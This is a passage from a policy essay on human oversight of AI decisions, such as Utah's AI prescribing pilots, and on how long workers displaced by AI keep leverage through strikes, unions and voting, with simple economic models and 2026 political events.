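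The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) always forbids the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's output causes. A patient who has a bad reaction can therefore still try to sue, whether or not a doctor saw the prescription.

Doctors also have some influence over whether the pilot continues. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A reviewer who often disagrees could keep the company from advancing. But the company's chief medical adviser is on the physician team overseeing the pilot, so at least one reviewer has a professional stake in its success. The safety target is also weaker than it sounds, because the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 0.6% even if none of 500 patients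 suffered any.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that experts can have little influence when they lack authority. In January 2026 the state let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of this only after the system was running, and in April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the board's role was advisory, and that the state could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe.

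The protest may still have had some effect. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that members of the board helped develop the acne pilot. They were consulted, but the state kept the power to stop the pilot.

### Why a poor reviewer may still be worth having

Keeping a person involved in a decision can be useful even if that person is bad at catching errors. A benefits officer who approves routine decisions without much thought can still refuse one that would cut off a critic of the government. She can also tell a reporter, testify in court or be sued. Software that makes fewer mistakes may do none of these things, so even a poorly designed requirement to involve a person can have some value for people who will never meet her.

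This is a good argument, and Green's evidence about accuracy doesn't refute it, but it works best when many people are involved. In the earlier example of 100 officials who each had a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, at least one was almost certain to refuse. If software does the work and five such officials review it, the chance of a refusal falls to about 23%. A leader could also choose those five for their loyalty.

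Reviewers also have to recognize the abuse. Someone who checks one file at a time may not notice that nearly all the rejected applicants live in districts that voted for the opposition. So a mandate meant to guard against abuse, unlike one meant to catch errors, would need more people, a view of the overall pattern and strong protection for anyone who refuses to go along, even if software could handle the individual files better.

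### Evidence of real power

Approval rates alone show little about how much doctors influence decisions. Slides from the State of Utah on the prescription renewal pilot report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The AI may be good, but doctors who see its answer first may also be adopting it, as the dermatologists did. To check, some doctors could write down their own decision before seeing the AI's.

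Regulators could also test human reviewers by planting mistakes. Airport security agencies already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A hospital could insert wrong AI recommendations into simulated cases and publish how many its staff caught and how long they spent on each case.

Another test is to vary the machine's advice while keeping the case the same. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) does this for college admissions, testing whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. If the decision changes whenever the score does, the reviewer adds very little. This test is useful because it doesn't require agreement on which applicants deserve a place.

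People outside the organization need records too. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT* describes a worker who got a dismissal reversed after system logs showed that a data entry error had triggered it. Without the logs, a reviewer might have approved the dismissal again.

The most direct evidence of whether human reviewers have influence is what happens after they overrule the software. A union or a court could ask how many reviewers did so in the past year, how many of those decisions stood, and how many of those reviewers still had their jobs.

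## How long the bargaining power of the first losers lasts

Strikes lose force as AI takes over the strikers' work, so some labor organizers conclude that the first groups to lose out have only a few years to win protections for everyone. Employers still need these groups, and many of their members still have a job and a union, while people who lose out later may have neither.

Vishal Reddy, who negotiates for nursing home workers, argues in Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* that unions should use their leverage to demand a 32-hour week at full pay. Anxiety about AI makes workers easier to organize, and few have yet lost their jobs, so he thinks "our leverage remains intact". Most unions ask for notice and consultation rules, which he considers necessary but too slow, because unions have to keep enforcing them while the technology changes. A shorter week would also make labor scarcer,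 giving workers more leverage later.

Brookings' *Workers must use their newfound leverage to protect their careers from automation* made a similar case during the post-pandemic labor shortage, when employers had about 10 million openings and only 8.4 million people were looking for work. It also warned that using this leverage may give employers more reason to automate. The shortage eased within a few years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, so workers can lose leverage even if machines don't improve.

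### Why a promise of payment may not last

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied a similar problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* They asked why ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave poorer men the vote, knowing those men would use it to tax the rich. They argue that the elites feared revolution, and that nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying the poor once the danger had passed, which economists call a commitment problem.

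In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. In some years the poor can threaten a revolution, and in others they can't. When the threat is real, the rich can either pay the poor that year or give them the vote permanently. Let T be the most the rich can pay each poor person in a year, q the chance that the threat exists in any later year, and β the value today of a dollar next year. The payments are then worth

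T × (1 + βq / (1 − β))

to a poor person. The vote secures T every year, so it is worth T / (1 − β).

Suppose T is $1,000 and β is 0.95. The vote is worth $20,000. If the threat exists in only one year in ten, the payments are worth $2,900, and people who could win a revolution may well refuse them. If it exists in nine years out of ten, the payments are worth $18,100, and people may accept them. Oddly, then, the model predicts that a well-organized majority is less likely to get the vote, because it can keep enforcing the payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

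The West Coast longshoremen could still win back their lost pay guarantee by striking, but workers whom AI is replacing may never regain their bargaining power. If these workers could enforce the $1,000 for only five years, the payments would be worth about $4,500. They should therefore prefer a lasting institution, such as a right to bargain, even if it brings in less money at first.

British history fits the model fairly well. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. After an economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed a reform that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties probably contributed too.

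The model is less reassuring about how long institutions last, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In France, nearly all men gained the vote after the 1848 revolution, but restrictions in 1850 took it from 2.8 million of them. Elites can also make up for lost formal power. *Political Economy Lecture 9* (Acemoglu, 2017) describes a model in which landowners spend money on informal power because there are few enough of them for each one's spending to matter. AI companies are also few, and could spend money to weaken a law they had failed to block.

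Two other differences make the lesson for AI less certain. Rulers facing a revolution had to respond at once, but an employer who expects better machines in two years can drag out the negotiations. The model also avoids Olson's free-rider problem by assuming that revolutionaries can deny the rewards to anyone who didn't take part, which campaigners for a general protection can't do.

### When an employer can afford a strike

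Suppose a strike would cost an employer $10 million a day if it had no machines, and that machines could keep a share *a* of the work going. The strike then costs 10(1 − a) million dollars a day. The workers have won a concession that costs the employer $2 million a day, and they would stay out for as long as the employer withheld it. The concession is worth keeping only while

10(1 − a) > 2,

which means until *a* reaches 80%. If *a* is 20% now and rises by ten percentage points a year, the workers have six years. If it rises by twenty, they have three.

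Real workers can't strike indefinitely, so they would probably lose their bargaining power sooner. If they could afford to strike for only 146 days a year, the employer would compare a maximum loss of $1.46 billion × (1 − *a*) with a concession costing $730 million a year. It could refuse the concession once *a* passed 50%.

But a strike can remain costly if people still do one step that everything else depends on. A terminal might automate 80% of its tasks and still have to close if nobody could fasten containers to the ships. So *a* has to measure the share of its business that an employer could keep running during a strike, which may be far less than the share of tasks that machines can do.

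Now suppose the workers win a rule instead of a payment, and it also costs the employer $2 million a day. The employer will want to repeal it once strikes stop being a threat, unless repeal has some other cost. If that other cost is *k* million dollars a day, the rule survives while

10(1 − a) + k > 2.

If *k* is 1, the first workers to lose out keep their bargaining power until *a* reaches 90%, but if *k* is above 2, they keep it even if machines can do everything. An institution can therefore outlast the workers' bargaining power only if repealing the institution has a drawback that doesn't depend on their labor.

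General protections tend to be harder to repeal than narrow ones. Hardly anyone else will object if a politician repeals a rule that protects only 5,000 crane operators, but repealing one that protects every employee in the state may lose the politician a lot of votes. The first losers therefore have a selfish reason to share what they win. But general protections have this advantage only while politicians need votes, and the gradual disempowerment argument is that AI could weaken that need as well.

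A shrinking group can also protect its power by keeping its members and attracting new ones. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *Inefficient Redistribution*, use this idea to explain why farmers often get price subsidies instead of cash. A farmer can take cash and leave, whereas a price subsidy rewards people for continuing to farm and draws others into farming, which preserves the group's political influence. They cite research finding that the American farm lobby lost influence from the 1960s to the 1980s as people left farming. By the same reasoning, even a generous buyout can weaken a union, because the members who accept it leave. A staffing rule preserves the union's power by keeping those members, but it doesn't necessarily preserve anyone else's power.

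How long a protection lasts also depends on its legal form. *Inefficient Redistribution* notes that money Congress appropriates runs out after two years, whereas tariffs and regulations last until someone repeals them. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in 2022 because Congress didn't renew it. If the program had been permanent, its opponents would at least have had to win a vote to end it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that the state give each citizen a key to a portion of computing power that only that citizen could use or lease. People could then withhold computing power, much as workers can withhold their labor. But the state would have to keep honoring the keys, and people who needed money might lease theirs to anyone who paid, as many Russians sold their privatization vouchers in the 1990s.

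*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes more familiar institutions: new union bargaining rights over AI, worker seats on company boards, and benefits that follow people between jobs. Workers could spend those benefits on union membership, training or legal help. The benefits would help people who change jobs often, but board seats and bargaining rights do little for people without an employer.

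### Strikes in partly automated trades

The American telephone strike of 1983 is a useful test because machines already connected most calls. About 675,000 workers walked out that August. Customers who dialed their own calls noticed little, but those who needed an operator or a repair had to wait. The Communications Workers of America still won a raise after 22 days. Automation had greatly reduced the strike's immediate effect, but the company couldn't put off repairs and installations forever.

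The East Coast dockworkers' 2024 strike had more force, because even partly automated terminals couldn't move containers without people. These two cases suggest that leverage can survive a good deal of automation. But both unions were large and well organized, so the cases probably overstate how well leverage survives for workers in general.

Workers at the fundraising website Kickstarter won a four-day week in 2021, helped by supportive managers and a labor shortage. Labor Notes reports that those conditions had reversed by 2025, when the workers struck for 42 days to defend it. The workers kept the four-day week after the conditions that made it possible had gone, but they needed a strike to do so.

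A contract in force can also protect workers without a strike. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), unionized reporters at Politico took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools it had introduced without their union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. Their union, the NewsGuild, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI provisions. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, management must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools. These contracts give workers real influence, but employers can try to remove the AI terms when they renegotiate.

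Most people don't have such a contract. Unions represented about 16.5 million American workers in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2% of the workforce. According to Axios, they represented 36% of education, training and library workers, 4.4% of workers in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance. Hampole and colleagues found the largest losses from AI in business, finance and engineering. So the claim that the first losers are organized is roughly right for teachers but wrong for most programmers and bank analysts.

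### How fast machines are replacing people

Measured job losses suggest workers have some time left to bargain. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes AI's economic effects as disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. Even call centers had lost only a small share of their jobs by October 2026.

But job losses can badly understate *a*. A company may keep agents it could replace with a chatbot because it is waiting for a contract to end or doesn't trust the chatbot with its best customers. If the agents went on strike, the company might turn the chatbot on for everyone and find that it worked well enough, and only then would the agents learn how little leverage they had.

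The pace can also change suddenly. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in a February 2026 post quoted in The New Republic that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December" but could now handle large tasks. A union contract typically lasts several years, so programmers who signed one in November could have bargained over a technology that was out of date by spring.

Manual workers may keep their leverage longer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that a shortage of robots could temporarily favor them over office workers, even after AI can do nearly everything. Electricians and nurses would then be better placed to strike for general protections than the accountants and programmers who lose work first.

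### Whether leverage could grow instead

Some people expect the opposite trend, because a campaign for general protections could gain allies as AI threatens more people, including lawyers and engineers with money and political connections. Sarita Gupta of the Ford Foundation, quoted in Futurism's *Worker's World*, thinks AI is "creating an opportunity" for the labor movement. A software engineer quoted by Axios describes a "large groundswell" of organizing among technology workers who have realized that good performance won't protect their jobs.

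The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, also doubts that technology determines leverage. In an overview, it attributes the decline in American workers' bargaining power to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and changes in economic policy. If so, legislators could reverse much of the decline. The institute's November 2026 report, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, recommends laws such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union. The institute's explanation is a good account of recent decades, when machines replaced only some kinds of work. It is less convincing as a forecast if AI comes to replace most kinds, because a right to strike gives little leverage to workers an employer doesn't need.

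The New Republic article argues that AI eliminates jobs before the people in them can form a common identity, and that professions will shrink because firms have stopped hiring beginners. But it also suggests that the shared experience of losing work could eventually unite people who never thought of themselves as workers. Both could happen, several years apart.

The disagreement is partly about two different kinds of leverage. Strikes lose force as *a* rises, while the number of voters with a grievance grows. Suppose that over six years *a* climbs steadily from 20% to 80% and the share of voters who have lost work to AI climbs from 2% to 20%. A strike costs the employer $8 million a day at the start, $5 million halfway through, when 11% of voters have lost work, and $2 million at the end. If winning a general law takes both strikers and voters, the best time to press for it could be a few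 years after the first losses, though nobody will know in advance exactly when.

### What voters did in 2026

The November 2026 elections gave this view some support. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. In South Carolina, a Democrat unseated a Republican senator after running ads about data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans as AI boosters. This count is weak evidence without the same figure for Republicans who kept their seats, because the party generally leaned toward supporting data centers.

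Few people voted mainly because of AI, though. Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI drove 1% of votes, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. So voters might welcome new rules without punishing politicians who fail to pass them. An organized group could therefore win some rules, but legislators could settle for weak ones.

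Much of the anger was also about data centers. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data center in their own community, but that is weak evidence of whether they would support a right to challenge a dismissal. Mills's article quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, as saying voters felt the world was "less and less in their control". That broader complaint sounds like a diffuse loss of influence, but it is one adviser's impression and isn't only about AI.

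Job losses may not lead to rules on AI. In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht pointed out that the most exposed workers tend to be young, urban office workers, and so tend to vote Democratic. Republicans could present AI as a trade in which coastal professionals lose jobs and construction work is created elsewhere. Leicht expected Democrats to turn against AI more readily, but warned against counting on layoffs to produce support for strong regulation. Politicians can respond to unemployment with retraining or tax cuts instead of regulating AI.

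California's experience fits both views. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated dismissals, in 2025 and signed the similar SB 947 a year later, after AI had improved. If improving technology were already reducing unions' political leverage, the second bill should have been harder to pass. But SB 947 was also weaker, without the right of appeal in SB 7.

### What could end the period early

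Congress could override the states where unions are strongest. In June 2026 a Democrat, Lori Trahan, and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, released a draft House bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

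That wording would probably spare SB 947, which covers how employers use AI rather than how companies build it. A broader three-year override would be more serious, because if *a* rose by twenty points a year, workers who began with substantial leverage could have almost none before states could act again. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue after Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, though it calls a federal standard possible. Such a standard could help workers in states without strong unions if it set a minimum that states could exceed.

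Some unions are already settling separately. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a labor movement divided over data centers. Private nonresidential construction spending outside data centers fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, so electricians, plumbers and carpenters badly need data center work. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions announced a training partnership with OpenAI, and in April they announced an agreement covering a data center campus in Michigan. Unions whose members build data centers have also led the opposition to temporary bans on them.

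Workers in the building trades unions may have more direct leverage over AI companies than any other workers, because the companies need data centers quickly and can't build them without electricians. The unions have used this leverage to get work and apprenticeships for their members, not general rules on AI. The leverage is also temporary, since a finished data center needs far fewer of these workers. A joint campaign with office workers would be most effective while construction is booming, but that is also when the building trades have the most to lose from one.

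The American Federation of Teachers has joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in training teachers to use AI, and its president doesn't support a national moratorium on data centers. The union could still bargain hard over AI in schools. But Mills Rodrigo adds that many workers' financial futures now depend on AI companies doing well, so even people who fear for their jobs may hesitate to support limits that would hurt their savings.

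### Dates to watch

Several scheduled events could show whether the first losers' bargaining power is running out. None would settle the question alone, because unions can lose members or votes for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Date | What to check | Sign that the period is closing |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | Federal bills to override state AI laws | Congress overrides state rules on employers' use of AI and puts nothing comparable in their place |
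| Early 2027 | Union coverage, 11.2% in 2025 | Coverage falls, especially in education, where it was 36% |
| By October 2027 | How California's next governor treats bills on notice and the right to challenge AI | More vetoes, or cuts to SB 947 soon after it takes effect in July |
| December 2, 2027 | The European Union's delayed rules on AI in hiring and management | Another postponement |
| November 2028 | The share of votes that AI drives, 1% in 2026 | The share stays low while job losses grow |
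| October 2030 | The end of the East Coast dockworkers' contract | Employers keep ports running through a strike, or the union gives up its limits on automation |

The most direct indicator is how much of its normal business an employer keeps going during a strike, and for how long. Someone could record this whenever workers in an exposed occupation strike. If an insurer handled 40% of its claims during a strike in 2027 and 85% during a similar one in 2029, its workers would have lost most of their leverage, even if none of them had yet lost a job.
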